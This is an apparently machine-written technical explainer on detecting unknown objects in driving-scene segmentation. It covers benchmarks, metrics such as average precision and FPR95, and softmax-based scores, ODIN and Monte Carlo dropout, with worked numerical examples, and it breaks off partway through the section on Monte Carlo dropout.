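# Softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout as pixel-level detectors of anomalous objects

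## Segmenting objects that no training class covers

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a street, a segmentation network labels one region as road, another as car and another as sky, and a self-driving system can use the resulting map to work out where the vehicle may go. A sofa lying on the road belongs to no class in the usual training data, but the network still gives its pixels one of the listed labels. Anomaly segmentation is the search for such pixels. The least demanding methods use the network's own uncertainty to find them. Softmax confidence measures that uncertainty from the output of a single pass, while Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

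### From pixels to labels

Most networks in this literature learned their classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mainly in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts et al., 2016) defines 30 classes for annotation and keeps 19 for evaluation, leaving out those that were too rare. Eight of the 19 cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, traffic sign, traffic light and pole. The finely annotated training split has 2,975 images.

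For each pixel the network computes 19 raw numbers, the logits, one per class. Write z_c for the logit of class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_19))

The pixel then receives the label of the most probable class. A 2048×1024-pixel image yields about 40 million logits and 2.1 million labels.

This procedure has no option for "none of these". The probabilities of the 19 known classes sum to one at every pixel, whatever the image shows. Even a uniform output of about 5.3% for each class produces a label. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger in a street scene, which a state-of-the-art network of the time labelled *person* with high confidence. Researchers call such a network closed-set because it can only output classes it was trained on.

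Cityscapes has a category called *void*, which annotators used for regions they could not identify and for things that match no other class, such as luggage, animals, chairs and movable trash bins. Cordts and colleagues exclude void pixels from both training and evaluation. The network therefore still produces an output for the pixels of a dog in a training image, but training never corrects it. One can train void as a twentieth class, but that class then covers only the things that happened to be in the training streets, a much smaller set than everything that might lie on a road.

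### What counts as an anomalous object

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomalous object as one that fits none of the classes the network was trained on. A car in a colour absent from the training data is therefore not anomalous, because it is still a car. The definition depends on how the classes are worded. Cityscapes labels a person on horseback as a *rider* but the horse as void, because it is an animal. A van is a car if the driver's cabin and the cargo space form one body, and a truck if they do not. Chan and colleagues concede that the boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws is fuzzy, and that void objects are not strictly unseen, since they appear in the training images.

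Much of the earlier work on out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs unlike the training data, dealt with whole images. A typical experiment tested whether a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles could tell them from photographs of house numbers. In a street scene, nearly all of the image is ordinary, and the detector has to locate the anomalous part.

Misclassification detection is closer to anomaly detection and easier to confuse with it. A misclassification detector should also find errors on classes the network knows, such as a distant bus labelled as a truck. Blum and colleagues tested this separately on foggy and otherwise difficult driving images. They point out that the test mixes several causes of error: noise in the input, novel objects, uncertainty about the model, and classes that are more or less common than in training. They expected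 softmax confidence to do well on this test but not on anomalies. A score's success at finding a network's mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that it finds unknown objects.

The term "anomaly segmentation" also appears in industrial inspection, where it means locating a scratch or similar flaw in a manufactured product, and in medical imaging, where it can mean locating the diseased part of a scan. Both uses involve a familiar thing in an abnormal state, whereas an anomalous object on the road may be in perfect condition.

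### The test sets

The oldest of the test sets is Lost and Found. In the paper *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) wanted to detect lost cargo and other small obstacles from the geometry of stereo images, so they did not make the set for segmentation networks. They recorded 112 sequences in 13 street scenarios with 37 types of obstacle, such as a pallet and a soccer ball, and annotated every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. In keeping with their purpose, the annotations outline the obstacles finely and the free road coarsely, and leave the rest of the image unlabeled. Children and bicycles count as obstacles, although both belong to Cityscapes classes.

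Blum and colleagues reworked this material for their benchmark, Fishyscapes. They removed the sequences with children and bicycles, thinned out the near-identical frames, and drew new masks that divide each image into anomalous objects, background of known classes, and void. Fishyscapes Lost and Found has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images. The camera setup is the same as for Cityscapes, but the scenery is different, with small residential streets, industrial areas and big parking lots, so a detector can raise false alarms just because the surroundings are unfamiliar.

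The other two parts of Fishyscapes are synthetic. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes validation images with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general-purpose dataset. The objects belong to classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cow, sofa, boat and aeroplane. Their size and position vary at random, but mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. There are 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones. Fishyscapes Web uses objects found on the internet by keyword search. The team planned to renew it every three months so that nobody could tune a method to a fixed set of objects.

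A detector tested on pasted objects may respond to traces of the editing rather than to the objects themselves. Blum and colleagues adjusted the brightness and colour of the objects for Web and later added motion blur and other effects. They kept the real photographs of Lost and Found partly as a check on this problem. A method that does well on pasted objects but fails on real ones may be relying on editing traces. However, the real objects are also far smaller, so it is hard to tell whether editing or size explains the difference.

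Chan and colleagues considered the synthetic images unrealistic and the existing real ones too uniform. Their benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, contains only real photographs, and its test labels are private. One of its two datasets, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 test images from the web, each showing a different scene. Together they contain 26 types of anomalous object, none placed there for the dataset. The objects can appear anywhere in the image and cover from 0.5% to 40% of it. The annotators also marked some regions as void, which excludes them from the evaluation, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights, because a driver doesn't need a warning about them even though they match no Cityscapes class.

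RoadObstacle21, the other dataset, has 327 test images from Switzerland and Germany. The team photographed 222 of them for this benchmark, and the other 105 come from the dataset in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020). The formal task is to find anything on the road that one cannot drive over, known or unknown. But the team chose objects that are also anomalous (stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps), so in practice the dataset also tests the narrower task of detecting anomalous objects. The evaluation covers only the road surface and what lies on it, so false detections on trees and house fronts don't lower a detector's score.

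Researchers still use these test sets, which date from 2016 to 2021. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) base their review, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a version of Lost and Found from which Chan's team filtered out the humans and bicycles. *OoDDINO* (2025), which proposes a newer detection method, reports results on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan.

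### Average precision, false alarms and chance level

An anomaly detector scores every pixel and flags those whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP), called AuPRC in some papers, is the area under the precision-recall curve. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

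Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the two anomalous ones have the highest and fourth-highest scores. Precision is 1/1 at the first anomalous pixel and 2/4 at the second, so the AP is their mean, 75%. Detecting at least 95% of the anomalous pixels requires detecting both. At that threshold the detector also flags two of the eight normal pixels, so FPR95 is 25%.

A detector that outputs random scores flags a random sample of the pixels at any threshold, so the expected share of anomalous pixels among those it flags equals their share in the whole image. Its precision is therefore the same at every recall, and its AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, equals the anomalous share. In Fishyscapes Static, about 45 million pixels are anomalous and 1.8 billion are normal. The anomalous share is thus 2.4%, close to the AP of 2.5% that Blum and colleagues measured for a random score. The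 FPR95 of a random score, by contrast, is 95% on any dataset, because flagging 95% of the anomalous pixels at random means flagging 95% of the normal ones too.

The table gives this chance level for the main test sets. The Fishyscapes values are the random baseline in Blum's results. The other three follow from the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues report, excluding void pixels.

| Test set | Anomalous objects | Area evaluated | AP of a random score |
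|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | real, on the road | whole image except void | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted from Pascal VOC | whole image except void | 2.5% |
| Fishyscapes Web (March and June 2019) | pasted from the internet | whole image except void | 2.6% and 2.8% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | real, anywhere | whole image except void | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | real, on the road | road only | 0.3% |
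| LostAndFound-NoKnown | real, on the road | road only | 0.8% |

An AP of 15% is therefore barely better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21 but about fifty times better than guessing on RoadObstacle21. Dividing each AP by its chance level does not make the datasets comparable either, because AP cannot exceed 100% and even a perfect detector on RoadAnomaly21 therefore reaches only seven times chance. Methods can be safely compared only on the same dataset.

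The share of anomalous pixels also changes what a given FPR95 means in practice. If anomalies make up 14.4% of the evaluated pixels, a detector with an FPR95 of 10% will be right about roughly 62% of the pixels it flags at that threshold. If they make up 0.3%, it will be right about under 3%, and a real obstacle will be hard to pick out among the false alarms.

Both measures count pixels, so one large object can outweigh many small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore add a measure that counts connected regions, or components. They threshold the scores, discard very small predicted regions, and compare what remains with the true regions. A true region counts as found if its overlap with the prediction, divided by the area of the two together, exceeds a threshold τ. The calculation forgives a prediction that spills over onto another true anomaly. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if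 the anomalous share of its pixels is τ or less. With TP for the regions found, FN for those missed and FP for the false alarms, the component-level F1 is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

and the benchmark averages it over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Suppose a street scene contains a cow of 20,000 pixels and a ball of 600. The detector marks 18,000 pixels of the cow, misses the ball, and raises one false alarm of 600 pixels on a shadow. F1 computed over pixels is 0.92, an excellent result. Counting components instead gives one hit, one miss and one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.5. The component-level score arguably better reflects how useful the detector is to a driver.

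### The assumption behind uncertainty scores

Methods based on the network's uncertainty rely on the intuition, as Chan and colleagues call it, that "anomalous image regions should correlate with high uncertainty". For a high AP, the network must be uncertain on the anomalous pixels and fairly certain on nearly all the others. The second condition is harder to meet when anomalies are rare. If anomalies fill 0.3% of the image and 1% of the normal pixels score equally high, a detector that catches every anomalous pixel has a precision of only 23%.

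Nobody can annotate the correct uncertainty of a pixel, so Blum and colleagues used anomalies as a stand-in when they built Fishyscapes. They treat the uncertainty estimate as a detector and measure how well it separates unknown objects from known ones, but they warn that estimating uncertainty and detecting anomalies are different aims. A network may be right to assign high uncertainty to the edge of a blurred kerb, and the benchmark will still count those pixels as false alarms. A poor AP is therefore good evidence that a score fails as an anomaly detector, but it doesn't show whether the score is a poor measure of uncertainty.

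## Softmax confidence, and why unknown objects receive confident labels

The simplest anomaly scores use the softmax probabilities that the label map discards. They need no retraining or changes to the network, but they work only when the most likely known classes get similar probabilities on an unknown object, and often one class gets a much higher probability than the rest.

### Three scores from one softmax output

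Write p_c for the softmax probability of class c and K for the number of classes. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the K values, and one minus it serves as the anomaly score:

s_MSP = 1 − max p_c

The score is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises to 1 − 1/K when all K classes are equally probable. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, the maximum is 0.947.

Softmax entropy takes all the classes into account:

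H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + … + p_K log p_K)

It ranges from 0 for a single certain class to log K for equal shares, which is 2.94 for 19 classes with natural logarithms.

A third score uses the gap between the largest probability, p_first, and the next largest, p_second. A small gap means a near tie, so the anomaly score is

s_gap = 1 − (p_first − p_second)

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) calls this the softmax distance, and *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) lists it under probability margins.

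All three scores rank pixels in the same order when there are only two classes, but they can disagree when there are 19. Suppose one pixel has a probability of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for sidewalk, while another has 0.5 for road and the rest spread evenly over the other 18 classes. MSP is 0.5 at both. The gap is 0 at the road-sidewalk pixel and 0.47 at the other, so the gap score ranks the road-sidewalk pixel as more anomalous. Entropy is 0.69 at the road-sidewalk pixel and 2.14 at the other, which reverses the order. Entropy's ranking seems better for finding unknown objects, because a tie between road and sidewalk is expected at an ordinary kerb. But it only helps if the probability at unknown objects is spread over many classes.

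None of these scores has a fixed scale. Some and Namboodiri compared three kinds of segmentation network on Cityscapes images. The transformer OneFormer produced fairly high entropy over most of the image, whereas SegFormer, also a transformer, and the older convolutional network DRN produced very low entropy at most pixels. No single threshold suited all the networks, or even all the images processed by one network, so they set a new threshold for each image. They were looking for misclassified pixels of known classes, but setting a threshold for detecting anomalies presents the same difficulty.

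### A baseline from image classification

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the MSP baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their vision experiments used classifiers that give one label to a whole image. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), then tested them on images from other collections. Their main measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image has a higher MSP than a randomly chosen foreign one; guessing gives 50%. A CIFAR-10 network reached 95% against photographs of scenes, and the digit network reached 85% against printed letters.

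The digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that MSP is a poor absolute measure of confidence but is useful for ranking inputs. They also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy, and got results close to those of MSP.

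Applying MSP to each pixel instead of the whole image is technically trivial. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) computed it at each pixel of skin-lesion images and pointed out that any classification network provides it "for free". MSP is still used in anomaly segmentation. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for driving scenes, includes it, and *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) calls it the "de-facto default" for detecting unknown classes.

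The good AUROC values from image classification carry over less easily to pixels in street scenes. AUROC does not depend on how rare the anomalies are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. In their tests, foreign images made up a large share of the data. In a street scene, anomalies may make up 0.3% of the pixels, and the normal pixels include long borders between classes, where the network's confidence is often low.

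### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a refinement of MSP called ODIN. It makes two changes. One is to divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_c(x; T) = exp(z_c/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and larger values flatten the distribution. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000. The other change is a small perturbation of the input. ODIN computes how the winning probability responds to each input value, shifts every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises that probability, and runs the network again on the altered image:

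x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max p_c(x; T))

The perturbation helps because it usually raises the score of a familiar image more than that of a foreign image with a similar starting score.

ODIN did much better than MSP on standard tests. Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images. MSP then wrongly accepted 34.7% of cropped images from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, while ODIN wrongly accepted only 4.3%. In a harder test, they trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as unknowns. MSP wrongly accepted 84.1% of the unknown images, and ODIN 81.1%. This test is arguably closer to the problem on the road, where the unknown object appears in a photograph from the same camera as everything else.

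ODIN also needs examples of what it is supposed to detect. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each foreign dataset using 1,000 images from it, though they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) considered it too lenient to tune a method on the kind of anomaly that appears in the test, and they left methods tuned this way out of their comparison.

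### What training rewards

Segmentation networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. For a pixel whose correct class is y, this loss is −log p_y. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_c)))

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes c. Only the lead of the correct logit over each of the others appears in the formula. A training step pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − p_y and each wrong logit down in proportion to its own probability p_c.

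The pushes weaken as the lead grows but never stop. With two classes, a lead of 4 gives a loss of 0.018, and a lead of 8 reduces it to 0.0003. Training therefore keeps widening the leads long after the labels are correct. The loss does not discourage large leads on objects outside the known classes. Their pixels have no correct class y, so, like the void pixels of Cityscapes, they contribute no term, and a network can label every sofa *car* with 99.9% probability without increasing its loss.

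Because the softmax uses the exponential function, a modest lead in one logit produces high confidence. If one of 19 logits is 5 higher than the other 18, which are all equal, its class gets a probability of 89%. A lead of 8 gives 99.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited this sensitivity as one reason the softmax seldom gives a uniform output for an unfamiliar input.

A classifier computes its logits from features, its internal description of the input. Its last layer divides the space of possible features into one region per class. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) shows that MSP and entropy flag an unfamiliar input if it lies closer to a boundary between regions than nearly all the training examples do. If an input lies deep inside the *person* region, the classifier confidently labels it a person, even if it is far from every person in the training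 data.

Pearce and colleagues also showed that a network can classify known classes accurately while its softmax confidence detects unknown objects poorly. They trained a small network several times on three handwritten digits, with the last layer's weights either frozen in different arrangements or learned, and then tested it on pictures of clothing. The network classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly with every arrangement, but softmax confidence detected the clothing well only when the directions of the class weight vectors were evenly spread or had been learned. The training loss was higher for the poor arrangements, so ordinary training favours a layout that helps detection, but as a side effect.

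### What the softmax discards

Adding the same number k to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(k), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits.

Ignoring a common shift in the logits does not affect the softmax's choice among known classes. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) even requires this invariance of methods that correct a network's probabilities, on the grounds that a common shift carries no predictive information. But the softmax can discard evidence of unknown objects this way, because low logits for every class may indicate that nothing in the image matches any known class well.

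An invented example with three classes (car, building and road) shows the effect. Entropy uses natural logarithms.

| Pixel | Logits (car, building, road) | MSP | Softmax entropy | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known car | (12, 4, 2) | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.9993 |
| Unknown object | (5, −3, −5) | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.9993 |
| Border of car and building | (6, 6, 0) | 0.499 | 0.702 | 0 |

The unknown object's logits are each 7 lower than the car's, so the two pixels have exactly the same probabilities. Any score computed from the softmax output of a single pixel is therefore the same for both. The border pixel ranks as the most anomalous of the three by every score, although its logits are high for two known classes. Any threshold low enough to flag the unknown object also flags the car and the border.

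ODIN's temperature scaling does not separate the car from the unknown object. At T = 1,000 both score 0.3353, and the border pixel still has a lower maximum probability, at 0.3340. According to Liang and colleagues' analysis, the score at high temperatures depends mainly on the average difference between the top logit and the others. That difference is 9 for both the car and the unknown object, so their scores match. ODIN's input perturbation could still separate them, since the two pixels' logits may respond differently to a change in the image.

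Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes*, describe the problem with border pixels more generally. If two classes both have high logits, the softmax gives each about half the probability and the pixel looks anomalous. They argue that the network's output may be uncertain about which known class the pixel belongs to, even when there is little doubt that it belongs to one. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found a similar problem in classifiers with hundreds of classes, where visually similar classes share the probability and familiar images get low confidence.

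Real networks can also give nearly the same confidence to a familiar and an unfamiliar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on a CIFAR-10 test image and a photograph of a house number. The softmax confidence was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the house number, while the largest logits, calculated from the reported values, were about 11.2 and 7.1. This pair illustrates how softmax loses information, but a single chosen example cannot show how often that loss matters.

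The softmax removes only the level common to all the logits, so the description in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), "discarding absolute magnitudes", is too broad. Multiplying the logits changes their differences and therefore the probabilities. If all the logits of the car in the example shrink by half, to (6, 2, 1), its MSP falls from 0.9996 to 0.976. Pearce and colleagues observed that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features in the last layer. Weaker features shrink the differences between logits much as a higher temperature does, which helps explain why MSP does better than chance.

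### Confidence far from the training data

Papers on anomaly detection often cite a theorem from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) to explain overconfidence. The theorem applies to networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

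The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, the logit of class c has the form α·(v_c·x) + a_c, with fixed weights v_c and a fixed constant a_c. Unless two classes tie for the largest v_c·x, the lead of the top class grows linearly with α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every input, provided no two classes have identical weights within a region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not prevent this, because a larger α offsets the division.

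Pixel values, however, have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore state that their theorem "does not directly apply" to images, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats this restriction. Hein and colleagues still tested the effect by scaling up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on colour images, enough in most cases to push the values out of the valid range. Even when they forced the values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the noise images received a confidence above 95%.

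The overconfidence was less extreme on ordinary photographs. The CIFAR-10 network had an average MSP of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on house numbers and between 0.738 and 0.764 on three other photograph collections, so its confidence fell on unfamiliar images but was still too high.

A sofa on a road is much closer to these photographs than to scaled noise. Its pixels have the same range of brightness and colour as those of a car, and it stands in a familiar street. The theorem shows that a ReLU network has no built-in mechanism that lowers confidence as inputs move away from the training data, but it does not predict that the network will label the sofa confidently. The theorem does not cover networks with attention layers, such as the transformers in newer segmentation systems, because they are not piecewise linear. That alone does not make them safer, since they are usually trained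 with the same kind of loss.

Pearce and colleagues offer an explanation that fits real objects better. They note that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image-classification tests, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. When they examined the failures, they found that overlap between the last-layer features of unfamiliar images and those of training images contributed more than confident extrapolation into empty regions. A network learns features that distinguish its known classes and filters out much of the rest. In a street scene, it may filter out the details that would identify a tiger, leaving features close to those of *person*.

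If overlap is the cause, restoring the overall level of the logits will not always help, because an unknown object with the same last-layer features as a car also has the same logits, including their level. The unknown object in the invented example is easier to detect because the level of its logits still differs. Pearce and colleagues worked with whole images from datasets that contain little ambiguity, so their AUROC values are weak evidence about street scenes, but the argument about features also applies to single pixels.

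### Three outcomes for an unknown object

Di Biase and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen when a segmentation network meets an unknown object. The network may outline the object correctly but give it a single wrong label, as with a bird labeled *person*. It may split the object into several labels, as with a dog labeled part *person*, part *vegetation* and part *terrain*. Or it may merge the object with its background, as with boxes on a street labeled *road*.

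Softmax entropy stays low both when an unknown object takes a single wrong label and when it merges with the background, because one known class has a clearly higher probability than the others at most of the object's pixels, as *car* does at the unknown object in the three-pixel example. A bird labelled as a person still appears on the map as something to avoid, but a box labelled as road does not appear at all. Di Biase and colleagues warn that a vehicle relying on such a map could drive into the box.

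Softmax scores detect an unknown object best when the predicted labels break it up into patches of different classes. The probabilities then spread over several classes, and entropy rises. The score may still be uneven across the object. It tends to be highest where two patches meet, while a pixel well inside the patch labelled *vegetation* can have most of its probability on one class and therefore low entropy.

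## Monte Carlo dropout, and how it can miss unknown objects

The softmax output of a single pass shows how confidently the trained network assigns a class, but not whether a slightly different network would assign another. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout checks this without training a second network, by running repeated passes and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty. If every pass gives an unknown object the same confident label, MC dropout misses it just as a single pass would.

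### Dropout in training and at test time

Dropout was developed to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. At each training step, every unit in the chosen layers has a probability r, the dropout rate, of having its output set to zero. Because any unit may be missing at a given step, the network learns not to depend too heavily on particular combinations of units. After training, practitioners normally switch dropout off and multiply the weights by 1 − r, so that each layer receives about as much input as it did in training.

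Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time. Each pass then draws a new random mask, so T passes give T outputs for the same input. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures its uncertainty. In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in steps and ran each of the twelve resulting images through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. The two images labelled 5 produced widely scattered softmax outputs, although a single pass could have returned a very confident 5.

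Rotating an image of the digit 1 moves it gradually from one known class towards another, across boundaries where a small change to the network changes the predicted label. An unknown object may lie far from any such boundary, so dropout may not change its label.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every possible set of weights w, given the training data D. This distribution, p(w | D), is the posterior. The prediction for an input x averages over it:

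p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and makes q as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that sets random columns of the trained weight matrices to zero, which has the same effect as dropping units. They showed that training with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, approximately fits this q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. Averaging T passes then gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the integral, hence the name. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) extends the argument to convolutional networks, which most segmentation systems of the time used.

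### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's weights, which more training data should reduce. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a fair coin. After many tosses, an observer knows that the probability of heads is close to 0.5, so little epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next toss is still as hard to predict as the first because of aleatoric uncertainty. A more precise sensor can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) note in *Concrete Dropout*.

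In a street scene, a blurred kerb would cause mainly aleatoric uncertainty, and a vehicle type with few training images would cause epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) use this distinction in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to choose which new examples a model should learn from.

Blum and colleagues report that Malinin and Gales consider aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty meaningful only for inputs that match the training data, and propose a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for other inputs. An unknown object would fall under this third kind, although it seems to be a case of epistemic uncertainty because the training data contained nothing like it.

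### The procedure for segmentation

Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla brought MC dropout to segmentation in 2015 with Bayesian SegNet. Its encoder reduces the image to a coarse grid of features, and its decoder expands the grid back to full resolution. According to Gal and colleagues, a search over possible placements favoured dropout in the middle layers, which hold the most weights. Kendall and Gal modelled both kinds of uncertainty for segmentation in 2017. In 2018, Mukhoti and Gal introduced Bayesian DeepLab and measured how well its uncertainty identified misclassified pixels. Blum and colleagues used this network for Fishyscapes, with the dropout layers in the encoder.

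The steps are the same in each case:

1. Place dropout layers in the network and train it with them.
2. Run T passes on the test image with dropout on. Pass t gives class c the probability p_c^t at each pixel.
3. Average the softmax maps, which gives each class the mean probability m_c = (p_c^1 + … + p_c^T) / T.
4. Compute an uncertainty score at each pixel from the average and the single passes.

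Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H = −Σ_c m_c log m_c

Mean entropy is the average of the entropies of the single passes:

E = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_c^t log p_c^t

Mutual information is the difference between them:

MI = H − E

Predictive entropy estimates the total uncertainty, mean entropy estimates the aleatoric part, and mutual information estimates the epistemic part. Mutual information is zero exactly when all passes give the same probabilities. Either predictive entropy or mutual information can serve as the anomaly score.

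The formula for mutual information in the Fishyscapes preprint apparently has a sign error. It has a minus sign before the sum of p log p, which is already negative, so it adds the mean entropy instead of subtracting it.

The number of passes varies between studies. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. DeVries and Taylor ran 20 passes on skin-lesion images, with a dropout rate of 0.5, and used the predictive entropy as their uncertainty map.

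### Three pixels

An invented example with two classes, road and sidewalk, shows what the scores can and cannot detect. It uses natural logarithms, so the largest possible entropy is 0.693.

| Pixel | Road and sidewalk probabilities | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred kerb | 0.5 and 0.5 in every pass | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Disputed surface | 0.9 and 0.1 in half the passes, 0.1 and 0.9 in the others | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
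| Unknown object | 0.97 and 0.03 in every pass | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the kerb and the disputed surface because their averaged probabilities are the same. Mutual information is higher for the disputed surface, where the passes give different predictions, and correctly low for the kerb, where every pass gives the same ambiguous prediction. This is the main advantage of MC dropout over the entropy of a single pass.

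Neither score detects the unknown object. Its predictive entropy is far below the kerb's, and its mutual information is zero. An ordinary road pixel that every pass labels *road* with 0.97 confidence has the same values.

Real passes always differ somewhat, but the softmax greatly reduces the differences when they all predict the same class. Suppose half the passes label the object *road* with a probability of 0.99 and the other half with 0.95. The road logit leads by 4.6 in the first half and 2.9 in the second, but the mutual information is only 0.007. If the same variation of 1.65 were centred on a tie, the probability of road would vary between about 0.70 and 0.30, and the mutual information would be 0.078, ten times as high. A score of 0.007 could still be enough to detect the object if nearly all the normal pixels scored lower, since average precision depends only on how the pixels rank.

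The passes might agree on an unknown object for several possible reasons. The evidence for these reasons comes mostly from proofs and small regression problems, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. Measurements on pixels provide indirect evidence.

### One set of trained weights

Every pass uses a masked copy of the same trained weights. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues argue that these copies differ because of the masking, and that their differences do not reflect what the data leave uncertain. They fitted a curve with ten weights and examined all 1,024 masked versions. None matched the true curve, so MC dropout gave the correct model zero probability.

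Because the dropout copies of a network share weights, they also share features. If two inputs produce the same features at the layer where dropout begins, every mask gives both inputs the same output, so running more passes doesn't help distinguish them. Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier had dropout only before its last layer, so the features up to that point were fixed. Pearce and colleagues traced many failures of softmax confidence to feature overlap, which also makes MC dropout fail if a sofa's features match a car's before dropout begins. Dropout in earlier layers varies the features, but all the copies come from one training run, in which the network may have learned to discard the details that distinguish a sofa from a car.

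Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, provide some support from regression. They trained several MC dropout networks from different random starting weights. The spread of predictions within each network was nearly constant over the whole input range. When they combined the networks, the spread increased where training data was missing, because the networks' predictions differed most there.

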